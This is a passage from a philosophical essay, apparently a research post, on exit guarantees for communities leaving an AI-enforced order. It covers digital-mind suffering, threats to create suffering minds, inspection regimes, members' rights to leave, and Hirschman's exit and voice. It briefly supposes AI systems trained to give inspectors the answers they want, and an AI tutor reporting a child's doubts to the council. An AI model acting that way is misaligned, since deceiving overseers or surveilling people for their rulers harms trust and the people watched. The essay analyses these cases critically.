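Suppose the settlers train a program that feels pain whenever it makes a mistake, because it learns faster that way. This harms nobody on the mainland, and the enforcer has promised to leave the settlers alone. But the program was not a party to that promise, it can't leave the island, and its pain is as bad there as anywhere else. Few people today would accept that a town could secede to keep slaves and then demand privacy from its neighbours. If the program really suffers, it has a claim to outside help, much as the slaves would.

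It is hard to know whether an AI system suffers. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, assumes that only *sentient* beings, those whose experiences feel good or bad, have moral claims. He argues that nobody can reliably tell which AI systems are sentient, because consciousness resists scientific explanation. One common proposal is to take inexpensive precautions with any system that is likely enough to be sentient, but estimates of that likelihood are too rough to show which systems qualify. Another is to avoid building any system that might be conscious. McClelland thinks this fails too, because people can't agree on how uncertain they should be. For example, only some confidently rule out consciousness in present language models.

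His solution is to avoid building AI with *valenced* states, which would feel good or bad if the system were conscious. Researchers may be able to rule these out without settling whether the system is conscious. Sharks, for example, lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so they don't experience colour whether or not they are conscious. Similarly, a system without valenced states can't suffer.

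This would at least give inspectors something to look for. Researchers have begun by studying which conversations language models choose to leave and how the models trade points against descriptions of pain. But a model may be imitating preferences from its training text or playing a character. Inspectors couldn't rely on complaints either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that people could design digital minds never to complain about their servitude.

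McClelland's ban would rule out happy minds as well as suffering ones, and it would stop any digital people among the leavers from having children or copying themselves. He accepts that advanced AI might need valenced states, in which case the ban would deprive people of its benefits, but he thinks critics have to show that it needs them. An island that relied on AI for its medicine would have more to lose than the mainland.

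The ban may be too narrow in other ways. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI system's moral standing need not depend on sentience. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) says that having goals or preferences might be enough for a system to fare well or badly, but that welfare in living things seems closely tied to experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) raises the prior question of which entity associated with a language model might have moral claims. Inspectors would have to decide whether to protect the stored model, each running copy or the character it plays.

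*AI Wellbeing* (2025) suggests that uncertainty about whether programs can suffer may never go away. In its example, someone can win ten dollars by pressing a button that may torture the person shown in a video. Pressing it seems plainly wrong because the gain is so small. By the same reasoning, settlers shouldn't run a program that may well be suffering just to save a little computing time.

It is harder to say what settlers should do when the program would save lives. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a company that trains robots with a very effective but painful algorithm. Legislators allow the algorithm whenever the company shows an ethics committee a clear need for it. Settlers could live with such a rule if they trusted the committee, but a committee appointed by the enforcer could reject every application in the name of robots that feel nothing. According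 to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, wrongly crediting AI with consciousness could also waste resources and hamper efforts to regulate AI for safety.

### Threats to create them

Anyone who cares about suffering minds can be blackmailed. The settlers could threaten to create a million minds in agony unless the mainland hands over a power station. They might otherwise have no wish to create such minds, and might have chosen the threat only because the mainland would find it abhorrent.

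MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, she spends the resources on things he doesn't value. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

The best argument for a ban is that even a few executed threats could ruin a good future. On many moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, and agony may take fewer resources to produce than a compensating amount of happiness. Suppose a unit of resources does 99 times as much harm when spent on agony as it does good when spent well. Threats carried out with 1% of all resources would then cancel the good done with the other 99%. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats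 even if this requires sacrifices. They add that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

An exit guarantee could make this problem worse, because a community that nobody may disturb has time to build the machines. Its threat would also be more believable if it could bind itself to carry it out. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, notes that groups might modify themselves or make binding commitments to make their threats believable. If technology made the enforcer's promise credible, it could also make the settlers' threat credible.

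It is hard to ban threats without also banning useful bargains. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that people with different values will trade, and that those who care about digital minds will pay others to treat those minds better. Paying the islanders to stop running painful programs is a trade if they already run them because they find them useful, but it is extortion if they started running them to get the payment. An inspector would have to work out whether the islanders would still run the programs if nobody on the mainland cared.

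The enforcer could exploit ambiguity about what counts as a threat. If the settlers refused to sell it food until it paid the rest of their exit share, it could call the refusal a threat and send in its drones. The guarantee could prevent this by banning only threats to take actions it already forbids. The ban should also apply to the enforcer, which could otherwise threaten to torment digital copies of anyone who tried to leave.

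MacAskill and Moorhouse say it isn't obvious that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would be stable. An exit guarantee has a small advantage here, because the enforcer can require leavers to accept a ban on threats before they receive their share, although the enforcer has no similar way to make itself accept one.

### Inspecting every computer

Bostrom makes the strongest case for inspection. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, one state without safeguards would endanger everyone. He calls such a state "a delinquent member of the international community", even if it governs well in other respects and refuses surveillance because its constitution protects privacy. He also imagines inspections as intrusive as necessary to keep states from rebuilding nuclear weapons. Inspection might even protect the settlers. If an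 enforcer that wanted their island accused them of building weapons, a trustworthy inspector could help them refute the charge.

Nuclear inspectors can search for rare materials and large factories. A ban on running minds that suffer is much harder to check, because the same chip can forecast the weather or run a mind in agony. Suppose the island has 1,000 chips and a forbidden program uses 100 of them. Inspectors who check 30 chips at random have a 96% chance of finding at least one of those 100. But if the program needs only eight chips, which may be enough to match a human brain, they have to check about 330 for the same chance. Someone could also start the program after the inspectors leave.

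To enforce a ban on even one suffering mind, inspectors would therefore need almost constant access to every computer on the island. Those computers would also hold the settlers' medical records, private letters and defence plans, so an inspector looking for a suffering mind could learn which of the island's drones were broken.

Bostrom describes a possible system of complete surveillance in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", his ironic name for a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. If the system cost $140 per person a year, it could cover the world for less than 1% of global output. Watching two thousand settlers would cost $280,000 a year, so the expense would hardly stop the enforcer. Bostrom does not claim that such surveillance would be good overall, and he warns that it could protect despots and leave people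 with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. Settlers who had to wear the tags would have gained little by leaving.

Inspection could also fail if a community is too far away. Tomasik asks what would stop people in a distant galaxy from destroying the inspectors. He suggests agreeing on terms before anyone sets out, or including members of each faction in every settlement so they can keep each other in check. Even without cameras in every room, a few mainlanders living on the island might notice a secret weapons programme. But the settlers might regard them as spies, and a religious community might not want neighbours who reject its faith.

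### Conditions that multiply

An enforcer that can add conditions later could make the guarantee worthless without breaking it. In the first year it might forbid engineered viruses, in the fifth the equipment needed to make them, and in the tenth the textbooks that explain the process. Each ban would have a plausible safety reason, but the island would end up unable to train its own doctors. Even UniGov, which Alexander imagines as benevolent, regulates how its islands bring up children.

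Whoever defines suffering could interfere even more. The enforcer might decide that religious fasting, strict schooling or childbirth without painkillers caused unacceptable suffering. It could justify intervening as merely applying the rule about creating minds that suffer, since children are minds the community creates. The rule would therefore have to exclude ordinary human reproduction, and the settlers would need separate protection for how they lived.

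MacAskill's summary raises a related worry that majorities may ban what a minority values most. Most rich countries, for instance, have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who thinks only pleasure matters might count among the best things money can buy.

Bostrom's argument supports preventive policing only against acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns. That limit would protect many ordinary minorities, but it does less for leavers, who may be leaving because nearly everyone condemns how they live. Catholics and Lutherans, for example, excluded Anabaptists from the Peace of Augsburg. If the enforcer controls schools and news, it may also be able to produce whatever supermajority it needs.

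Bostrom also warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Departing communities would be such experiments, so such a government would have an extra reason to find that they had breached a condition of leaving.

### How to limit the enforcer's power

The simplest safeguard is a closed list of conditions, fixed when the order is founded, which nobody can extend without the departing communities' consent. Settlers would know before they left what they were agreeing to. But the list could not cover unforeseen dangers, and *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* guesses that at least half of the risks to a galactic civilisation are still undiscovered. A community secretly developing something that posed one of these risks would have a strong reason to veto a new rule against it.

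The founders could partly solve this by defining weapons by their effects. They could adopt Bostrom's threshold and forbid any device that could kill 15% of the world's population, whatever technology it used. Somebody would then have to decide whether a new device met the threshold, and the enforcer could exaggerate the danger.

A body that the enforcer does not control could judge the evidence instead. The enforcer and the communities might each appoint half its members, much as equal numbers of Catholics and Protestants heard certain disputes in the Holy Roman Empire. The enforcer would have to show that an activity seriously threatened people outside the community, or minds inside it that had not consented. This test can cover new dangers, but settlers would be less sure in advance what it forbade. The process would also be slow, and Bostrom thinks that in a bad case people might have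 only hours or days to act after a dangerous discovery. The body could let the enforcer suspend an activity for thirty days while it deliberated, but it would then need to prevent repeated suspensions. A dominant enforcer might also ignore its rulings, as the king of Prussia ignored the emperor's court.

The remaining approach is to make inspection reveal as little as possible, which Bostrom calls "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before a surveillance system could operate, and each official would see only the information she needed. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* quotes a proposal for a monitor that instantly deletes everything irrelevant and can raise an alarm but has little power of its own. For example, a sealed device on the island's DNA-making machine could compare every order with a list of dangerous sequences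 and report only the matches. The settlers would still have to trust that it contained no hidden transmitter.

Such a device can check only what its designers can state exactly, and nobody can yet write an exact test for suffering. This may change if McClelland is right that science can answer questions about valence. For now, the device could only enforce a crude substitute, such as a limit on the computing power each program may use. A low limit would stop more suffering minds from running, but it might also shut down the AI in the island's hospital.

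Inspectors could instead look only for programs large enough to find by sampling, like the one that used 100 chips. That would prevent large-scale suffering while leaving most of the island's computers private. But a cruel settler could still hide a single tormented mind on eight chips, and that mind would go unprotected for the sake of everyone else's privacy. Free societies already accept something similar when they refuse to put cameras in every home, although they know some children suffer there.

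## Must a departing community let its own members leave?

The mainland could keep every promise it made to the two thousand settlers and still leave some of them trapped. Suppose that five years after they land, the island's council bans unauthorised sailing and locks up the boats. A woman who wants to go back can't, and the mainland has promised not to interfere. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) calls the usual answer the "exit right solution", under which outsiders leave a group alone as long as each member can decide for herself whether to stay.

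### Fatima's village

In *The liberal archipelago*, Chandran Kukathas (2003) argues that freedom of association is the fundamental principle of a free society. People may live under whatever rules they and their associates accept, and may leave when they can no longer do so in good conscience. In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, Norton (2021) explains that on this view freedom of association is valuable even to people who have no interest in freedom, because it lets them live by their beliefs whether or not they chose them freely.

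According to Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, Kukathas limits a group's power only by banning slavery and physical coercion and by requiring groups to tolerate one another. Outsiders therefore may not impose equality or free speech on a group that rejects those values. He gives the example of Fatima, who lives in a village where her role is to be a wife and mother. Nobody forbids her to leave. Kukathas counts her as free even if she doesn't know she could leave, because she has not rejected the life she has. Alexander's UniGov, by contrast, would send her a teacher to tell her about the other islands.

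In the 1990s Kukathas said that groups would be bound by a ban on cruel and degrading treatment, but in 2002 he conceded that his liberal order could contain female genital mutilation and would leave children "at the mercy of their groups". He accepts this because he doesn't want to give a state the authority to decide what is right in a society whose members disagree about it. States have abused that authority. For much of the twentieth century, Australian officials took Aboriginal children from their families, supposedly for the children's own good.

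His 1992 article "Are There Any Cultural Rights?" adds that leaving is a substantive freedom only if a wider society is open to people who leave their groups. For the settlers, the wider society is the mainland. If the enforcer won't take them back and no other state will accept them, they are trapped even if their own council unlocks the boats.

### What a person needs in order to go

Baccarini and Perhat answer with the example of Meliha, a woman who lives in a similar village and hates it. She stays because she has never heard of anywhere else. If somebody told her, she would still face a journey that would probably kill her, and then a society where she had no idea how to support herself. Nobody coerces her. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that members need to know about the alternatives, be able to judge their own situation and have a realistic prospect of a decent life elsewhere.

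The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that many real women and girls are in a position like Meliha's. Groups that restrict women often give girls less schooling, marry them young, make divorce harder for wives and bring girls up to expect a subordinate role, so the members with the most reason to leave are the least able to. Okin also thought it unfair to make a woman choose between enduring this treatment and losing her family and her people.

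Green (1998), in *Rights of Exit*, considers the reply that anyone who dislikes a group's rules can "love it or leave it". Citizens can often emigrate too, yet nobody thinks this entitles a government to abolish fair trials. Green says Kukathas would have to show that leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a state that members need no other rights. That may be true of a chess club, but it can't be true of a departing community, because anyone who leaves the island leaves a group and a state at the same time. If Green is right, the council owes the islanders the rights that a state owes its citizens.

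Kukathas replies that every choice means giving something up, and that a group needn't protect its members from that. An employer who raises a worker's wages makes it more costly for her to quit, and has done nothing wrong. But suppose her job pays 50 and the next best pays 40, so quitting would cost her 10. The employer can double that cost by raising her pay to 60, or by spreading rumours about her until nobody else will offer more than 30. A village that keeps girls ignorant is closer to the employer who spreads rumours, because it makes their alternatives worse.

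Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), judges the losses a former member suffers by whether the group was entitled to impose them. A Catholic whom the Church excommunicates can no longer take communion, which is part of no longer being a member. Her old friends may stop inviting her to dinner, since they can choose their own company. But the Church may not have her fired or take her house, and Barry would hold it responsible for those losses.

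Kukathas also points out that the village elders have consciences. If they sincerely believe that educating girls is sinful, respect for conscience seems to protect them too. He would settle such disputes by separating the two sides, though he says no fundamental right can fix the terms because the sides disagree about what is right. Baccarini and Perhat object that the elders are claiming a right to decide how other people live. If conscience entitles them to keep people ignorant, it would seem to entitle them also to lock the gate, or to attack a neighbouring village whose habits they think sinful. Kukathas has no good answer, because his own theory puts the freedom to leave above the wishes of those who want to keep people in.

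### Leaving a Hutterite colony

In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the terms of separation from a colony of Hutterites, Anabaptist farmers who hold their property in common. The Interlake Colony in Manitoba had expelled some members who had joined another denomination, the Radio Church of God, and they sued for a share of the colony's assets. The court upheld the expulsions and gave the expelled members nothing, as Esau reports in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes*.

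Justice Ritchie wrote for the majority that the colony, though prosperous, was not a business whose members could claim the profits. He considered it "merely an arm of the church" and found no partnership to divide. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion and that a church may not make rules that take this freedom away.

*Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), a Court of Appeal tax case about colonies in Alberta, reproduces the kind of rules that worried him. Members promise to work only for their keep. Anyone who leaves loses all claim to the colony's property, including whatever he owned when he joined and anything he inherited later. The tax authorities had taxed each member on an equal share of the colony's profits, but the court held that members had no such share and could owe tax only on their food, lodging and other support.

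It is unclear how Barry's distinction applies here. The colony can say that losing the property is like losing communion, because common ownership is part of the religion. This is a good answer to a man who joined at thirty with a farm of his own and knew the rules, but a poor one to someone who was born in the colony and worked there from childhood. He may have accepted the rules when he was baptised as an adult, but by then he had no money and had never lived anywhere else.

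Fair procedures did little to help expelled members. In 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada overturned the expulsion of several men from another Manitoba colony, Lakeside, because they had not received adequate notice. The colony gave proper notice and expelled them again. A Manitoba court then held that the men had no claim to the colony's assets, although they had lived there all their lives.

It can also be hard to tell whether a member has left or been expelled. The Supreme Court of Canada explained in the Lakeside case that when a Hutterite refuses to accept his punishment, the church considers him to have removed himself. If an exit guarantee promised a share only to members who left voluntarily, or only to those the community expelled, the member and the community could dispute which had happened.

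Groups of dissenters did better than individuals. In the 1990s Manitoba's hundred or so colonies split almost evenly into two factions, and some colonies were divided internally. Esau reports that the leaders ended most of the lawsuits by agreeing to divide the disputed colonies' assets in proportion to the number of members on each side. So commonly owned property can be divided. But each faction was large enough to cause the other serious trouble, and a lone dissenter has far less bargaining power.

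### Two years of school

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned what a community must teach its children. According to Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the state required children to attend school until they were sixteen, and three Amish fathers refused for religious reasons to send their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, to high school. The US Supreme Court sided with the fathers. In a passage reproduced by the website Mormonr, it found that going without another year or two of school would not damage the children's health or prevent them from supporting themselves or being responsible citizens.

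Justices White and Douglas looked more closely at the children in their separate opinions. Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, notes White's point that many Amish children leave the faith when they grow up and have to make their way in the wider world. White still voted with the majority, since the fathers wanted their children to skip only the last years of school. Douglas dissented in part, because he thought the children's own wishes should decide the matter. Only Frieda Yoder had testified that she agreed with her father, so Douglas accepted the ruling for her family and rejected it for the other two. Justice Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested the children disagreed with their parents, but this is weak evidence because nobody had asked the other children.

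Douglas's remedy would help a girl who already wants to go to high school but is afraid to say so at home. It would do less for a girl like Fatima, who at fourteen will probably repeat what her parents taught her.

### Children born on the island

The founders chose the island, but in about eighty years almost everyone there will have been born on it. Locke thought that a father cannot promise his son's obedience, and the same should apply to a founder who accepted the council's rules. The children never agreed to those rules, so their claim to leave is stronger than their parents' was.

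The court's reasoning in *Yoder* relied on the society the children might enter. Somebody with eight years of schooling could find work in Wisconsin in 1972. An islander with the same schooling might be unemployable on an automated mainland. But if machines did all the work there and everyone received an income, she could live as well as her neighbours without qualifications. She would still need to know how to read a contract and recognise when an AI system was trying to manipulate her. The ability to earn a living would no longer be a good test of whether a community had educated its children well enough to leave.

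Otsuka demands more than the court did. Even a theocratic community would have to educate its young people to make an informed choice between societies, and enable them to leave without endangering their welfare. He admits that this could threaten such a community's survival. Baccarini and Perhat infer that its leaders will refuse, and they ask who would have the right to make them comply.

AI could also give parents far more control over their children. An Amish teenager can see from passing cars that other people live differently, but an island child whose AI tutor had answered her questions since infancy might know only what the council wanted her to know. The tutor could also report her doubts before she had told anyone else. A modest rule would require the community to teach every child that other places exist, how to reach them and that nobody may punish her for going. The community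 could decide the rest of the curriculum.

### Minds built to stay

Suppose the islanders run their hospital with an AI system that has moral claims and that they trained to want to work only there. By the standard Kukathas applies to Fatima, the system is free because it has never rejected its life.

Baccarini and Perhat reply to that standard with the case of Meghan, a judge who convicts a man after an intelligence agency has hidden some of the evidence from her. She follows her best judgment, but they say she is really following the manipulators' conscience. The same objection would apply if the islanders had lied to the hospital system about the outside world, but they might have told it everything, and it might still prefer the hospital. Meghan would have judged differently if the agency had left her alone, whereas the system had no preferences until the islanders trained it. Information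 and the means to leave would rescue Meliha but would change nothing for the system.

If the islanders did anything wrong, they did it when they designed the hospital system, so a right to leave comes too late. Parents also bring up children to love their home, but the children often grow up to disagree. A better rule would forbid creating a mind that would stay however badly its owners treated it. Inspectors could describe kinds of mistreatment to the hospital system and ask whether it would want to leave. If it would stay in every case, its contentment would be no evidence that the islanders were treating it well. Its makers could train it to give the answers inspectors want, so the inspectors would have to examine the training too.

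Such a rule would cause trouble for the exit guarantee, because the AI guardian that might protect the island is supposed to keep its post whatever happens. If guardians could suffer, the settlers' freedom would depend on minds that could suffer and were not free to leave. McClelland's proposal to build only systems without good or bad feelings would avoid this, if a system as capable as a guardian can be built that way.

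A digital mind that does want to leave also needs a computer to run on. Meliha can walk out of her village with nothing and survive for a few days, but a program without a computer stops at once. The islanders also couldn't meet their obligation by releasing one copy of the hospital system while keeping another running that equally wanted to leave.

### Who would check?

Any duty to let members leave gives the enforcer a reason to come back, since it could land troops whenever it claimed that someone on the island was a prisoner. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that a central state has to protect people's ability to leave. But they have in mind a constitutional democracy whose own abuses violate its basic law, while the settlers' nearest central power is the enforcer they left.

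Outsiders could instead refuse to get involved, as American courts did in the Hutterite split. Church Law & Tax (1995) describes how a federal court in South Dakota declined to decide a property dispute because it would have had to examine the colony's religious doctrine. Its refusal left the property with whichever faction already had it. A strict promise to leave the island alone would likewise favour whoever controls the harbour.

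Finding out whether people want to leave is much less intrusive than searching every computer for minds that suffer. A neutral ship could visit an island community twice a year and take anyone who reached the quay. Some people wouldn't be able to get there, so the ship's officers could also interview every islander in private at eighteen. In a community of two thousand with an even spread of ages, about thirty people reach that age each year, so the interviews would take a few days. The officers wouldn't need to see the island's defence plans. Digital minds would be harder to interview, because the officers would need access to the computers that ran them.

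The guarantee should also limit what happens when the officers find a prisoner. UniGov would respond by burning the city. A safer rule would let outsiders remove the person who wanted to leave and do nothing else, so an enforcer looking for an excuse to take the island would gain very little from a false accusation. Other departing communities could provide the ship and crew. They would have their own reasons to keep the enforcer out, though they might also go easy on the islanders, hoping for similar treatment when their turn came.

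### No duty, a duty to permit departure, or a duty to pay

If the guarantee imposed no duty on departing communities, the enforcer would have no excuse to inspect them. This arrangement might be tolerable for a few dozen adults who all joined knowing the rules, at least until one of them changed her mind or had a child. Anyone else would get a new ruler and lose the ability to escape. Even Kukathas, who asks less of groups than almost anyone, would reject such an arrangement.

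A duty to let members leave would require little more than the ship and the interviews. It would free the woman whose boat the council had locked up. But a lifelong Hutterite who left would have only his skills, and the duty would be of almost no use to a digital mind.

There is a good argument for also giving a member who leaves a share of the community's money. Suppose the mainland paid a community of 2,000 settlers 100 for each person, or 200,000 in total. If one settler returns a month later with nothing, the other 1,999 keep her 100. The mainland paid that 100 only because she was one of the settlers, although she may have agreed to pool it.

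Giving departing members a full share of the community's property could still be too much. The kibbutz evidence suggests that making leavers forfeit property helps hold together a community whose members share their income, and most members may want it to last. Paying out full shares would also require someone to value the island's reactor, which would bring in accountants from the mainland.

A fixed payment avoids most of this. The settlers could deposit 5% of their exit share, or 10,000, with a neutral party before they sailed. That would give 20 to each of the first 500 people to leave the island, and nobody would have to inspect the island's accounts. People born there could receive more than founders, since they never agreed to pool anything, and a digital mind could receive enough hardware to keep running. The payment should be automatic, because some people won't sue for it. Esau reports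 that the Lakeside dissenters gave up any claim to the colony's assets because their faith forbade them to sue.

The fund would not be enough if half the island wanted to go. The islanders would then have to divide what they owned, as the Manitoba Hutterites did, and each half would need somewhere to live.

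## Does a right to leave weaken reform from within?

If the two thousand settlers were the mainland's most determined critics, their departure may make life worse for the people they left behind. Suppose 100 people vote on whether to end a curfew, and 55 want to end it. If 12 of the 55 emigrate before the vote, the curfew survives by 45 votes to 43. The 43 could emigrate too, but some of them love the place or have parents to look after. If the border had been closed, all 55 would have been there to vote, and the curfew would have ended.

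### Who leaves first

The economist Albert Hirschman made this problem famous in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called *exit*, or try to change it from within by complaint, protest or vote, which he called *voice*. He noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, although they would have made the best critics. When a state school gets worse, the parents who mind most move their children to private schools, so they no longer complain at the state school's parents' meetings.

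One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which ran badly even though lorries were taking its customers. Competition didn't force the managers to improve because they could cover the lost revenue from the public treasury, and the customers who most needed reliable transport switched to lorries instead of pressing for better trains.

Hirschman thought loyalty could delay exit. A member attached to an organisation stays longer than self-interest alone would keep her, and in the meantime she has a reason to try to improve it. He also saw that rulers may be glad when critics leave. Latin American governments had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and he suggested that the region's generous asylum practices were almost a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

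Exit weakens reform much less where people had no voice to begin with. Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, argues that for such people the ability to leave can be an easy and effective form of power. A farmhand who isn't allowed to speak at the village meeting can still move to another farm, and his leaving doesn't deprive the meeting of a critic.

### When rulers listen

The possibility of leaving can also make protest more effective. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) use a game between a government and a citizen to show when this happens. The government has just taken something from the citizen, say 100 in new tax. She can accept the loss, leave, or protest, which costs her 20. If she protests, the government either returns the 100 or ignores her. If it ignores her, she then either stays or leaves.

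Suppose she would be 30 better off if she left than if she stayed and paid, and her staying is worth 150 to the government because of her work, taxes or support. If the government ignored her protest, she would leave, and it would have the 100 but not the 150. It therefore gives in. She foresees this and protests, because recovering 100 at a cost of 20 is better than leaving for 30. Other values produce other outcomes:

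| What she gains by leaving | What her staying is worth to the government | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 150 | She stays and says nothing |
| 30 | 150 | She protests and the government gives in |
| 90 | 150 | She leaves without protesting |
| 30 | 50 | She leaves without protesting |

The government gives in only if she would leave otherwise and it values her staying more than what it took. In the first row, it needs her but knows she will stay anyway. In the last row, she would leave, but it would rather keep the 100. Hirschman wrote that people often decide whether to leave by judging whether protest would work. Clark and colleagues think he had this backwards, because protest works only if the protesters could leave.

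The first three rows suggest that an exit guarantee can be too small or too large to support reform. Raising the value of leaving from −10 to 30 gives a silent citizen influence. Raising it to 90 makes her leave without protesting, although the government would have given in if she had protested. Protecting protest would keep more critics from leaving. If protesting cost her only 5, she would gain 95 from it, more than the 90 from leaving, so she would stay and protest.

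In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to impose the tax at all. It spares only people it depends on who could also leave, so the most powerful citizens may never need to protest. Clark and colleagues cite Mexico between 1876 and 1929, where governments were responsive to industries that used advanced technology and skilled people, but preyed on most of the population.

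People who can't really leave sometimes gain influence by threatening to, because the government can't tell them from people who can. An AI enforcer that monitored everyone might be able to detect these bluffs from people's savings, their relatives' health and whether they had ever looked up ticket prices. It could then ignore anyone who was bluffing.

The game probably understates what people can do when they can't leave. Clark and colleagues assume that a protest does the government the same harm whether or not it gives in, but a strike continues until the two sides settle. If dockers with nowhere to go shut the ports and the government stands to lose 200, it would do better to return the 100. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply to both Warren and the game, argues that people gain power when leaving is easy and also when it is hard, since limits on exit encourage them to act together. They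 are worst off when leaving is moderately hard, perhaps because the organisers can go while most people can't credibly threaten to follow.

### What happened in East Germany

East Germany provides the most detailed evidence on both mechanisms. Well over two million people left for the West before 1961. The government needed their labour, but it built the Berlin Wall instead of listening to them. The simple game leaves out the option of making it harder to leave. *Why Did East Germany Deter Emigration Through Imprisonment?* finds that the government kept using this option, imprisoning more of the people who tried to cross illegally when economic prospects in West Germany improved.

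The government also let selected people emigrate. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, coded more than 20,000 pages of declassified applications to emigrate. Active opponents were more likely than others to get permission, but also more likely to be punished for applying. Pensioners were more likely than average to get permission, and professionals less likely. This is roughly what one would expect if the government wanted critics to leave and professionals to stay.

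The application process helped the secret police identify critics who had previously kept their opinions private. Officials usually rejected a first application to see whether the applicant would persist. Those who did, or their relatives, might lose their jobs, so only people strongly opposed to the government were likely to continue.

Lueders (2025), in *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, tested whether getting rid of such people worked. Under international pressure, East Germany relaxed its emigration rules in late 1983, and an additional 65,200 people left. Lueders compared how recorded crime changed in places that lost many people and places that lost few. At first, crime of all kinds fell where more people had left. Several years later, ordinary crime was still lower there, but border-related political crimes, mostly escape attempts, had risen sharply.

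Lueders attributes the rise to growing demand for emigration. Emigrants gave their friends and relatives a contact in the West. Their success also showed their neighbours that the government rewarded defiance, so more applicants broke the law on purpose. An internal government report estimated that each permitted departure normally produced one or two new applicants. If so, letting 1,000 critics go would leave the government with at least as many as before. But an earlier version of the paper reported that the emigration wave reduced participation in the 1989 revolution and that the new demand for emigration offset only part of this effect, so the departures seem to have weakened protest overall.

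In East Germany, departures and protest grew together in 1989. Hungary began to open its border with Austria in May, and by autumn tens of thousands of East Germans had escaped that way. Crowds in Leipzig and other cities shouted "We want out", while others answered "We'll stay here" and demanded reform. The government opened the Wall in November. Hirschman had treated exit and voice mainly as alternatives, but in his 1993 paper *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* he concluded that in this case they had combined to bring down the regime. The departures encouraged some people to demand the same freedom and alarmed others who wanted to save the country by changing it.

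In 2003, Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim analysed figures on emigration and protest in East German counties during 1989. They found that protest increased with emigration up to a point and then declined. They argue that when a few people leave, their neighbours learn how widespread discontent is, but when too many leave, those who remain lose the friendships through which people organise. Pfaff adds in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* that the mass departures gave protesters a focal point.

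A permanent right to leave would probably work more like the years before 1989 than like 1989 itself. That year, East Germans who had been unable to leave for decades all suddenly saw on television that others were escaping. If the border had always been open, each person would have left when she lost patience, and few departures would have surprised anybody. The East German case is also hard to reduce to a rule. Köhler and colleagues derived 112 testable predictions from six versions of Hirschman's theory and compared them with data for 1970 to 1989, but none of the six versions could fully explain what happened.

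Losing critics may affect a country's politics for decades. *Exit and Voice*, a study of Germany from 1848 to 1933, examines the million or more Germans who emigrated to the United States after the failed revolutions of 1848. Places with emigration rates one standard deviation higher between 1848 and 1854 went on to have Nazi vote shares 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher. The study finds no such pattern for waves of emigration with economic causes, which suggests that it mattered who left. But the votes came about eighty years later, and places that produced many refugees in 1848 may have differed in other ways that nobody measured.

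### When a whole region can leave

A region that secedes takes its land and its taxpayers with it, so its threat to leave can be stronger than an individual's. In 1987 the economists James Buchanan and Roger Faith called secession "internal exit" and argued that the threat of it limits how heavily a majority can tax a minority.

A right to secede protects a minority only as well as the minority could manage on its own. Suppose 100 people share a defence system that costs 1,000, however many people it protects. Equal shares would be 10 each. If a minority of 40 seceded, its own system would also cost 1,000, or 25 each, so the majority can charge each of them up to 25 before they would gain by leaving. At that rate the minority pays the whole 1,000 and the other 60 pay nothing. If new technology let the 40 defend themselves for 400, they would need only 10 each, and the majority could not charge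 them more than an equal share.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in 1991 that the threat of secession can damage a democracy. He accepted that secession is sometimes morally justified, but thought a constitution should not include a right to it. A region with most of the country's oil could threaten to leave whenever it lost a vote, and might get its way on matters unrelated to oil. Every ordinary decision would then put the country at risk. People who expect to stay together have more reason to compromise and to invest in projects that pay off slowly, much as a couple may work harder at a marriage that neither can easily end.

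Sunstein's warning is most serious for an automated state that still has a working democracy, because where there are no elections, there is usually little political compromise for threats of exit to disrupt. The warning also applies more to regions than to emigrants, since one family can't block a budget by threatening to move. A delay before secession might help to separate real grievances from bluffs. If a region had to win two votes, three years apart, before seceding, it couldn't plausibly threaten to leave over this year's budget. But a delay would also trap people in urgent danger, so individuals should keep the right to leave at once.

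### When the enforcer needs nobody's work

In the game, a citizen who could leave had influence because the government valued her staying at 150. If machines can do her job, her staying may be worth only 5 to an enforcer. The enforcer would then ignore her protest and keep the 100, and she would have to leave or put up with the tax. The exit guarantee would still help her, but her threat to use it would no longer restrain the enforcer. The Nigerian railway's managers were in the same position, because the treasury replaced whatever they lost when customers left.

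Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear that this could happen to whole populations without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Markets might also respond less to what people want as AI systems came to control more of the economy's resources.

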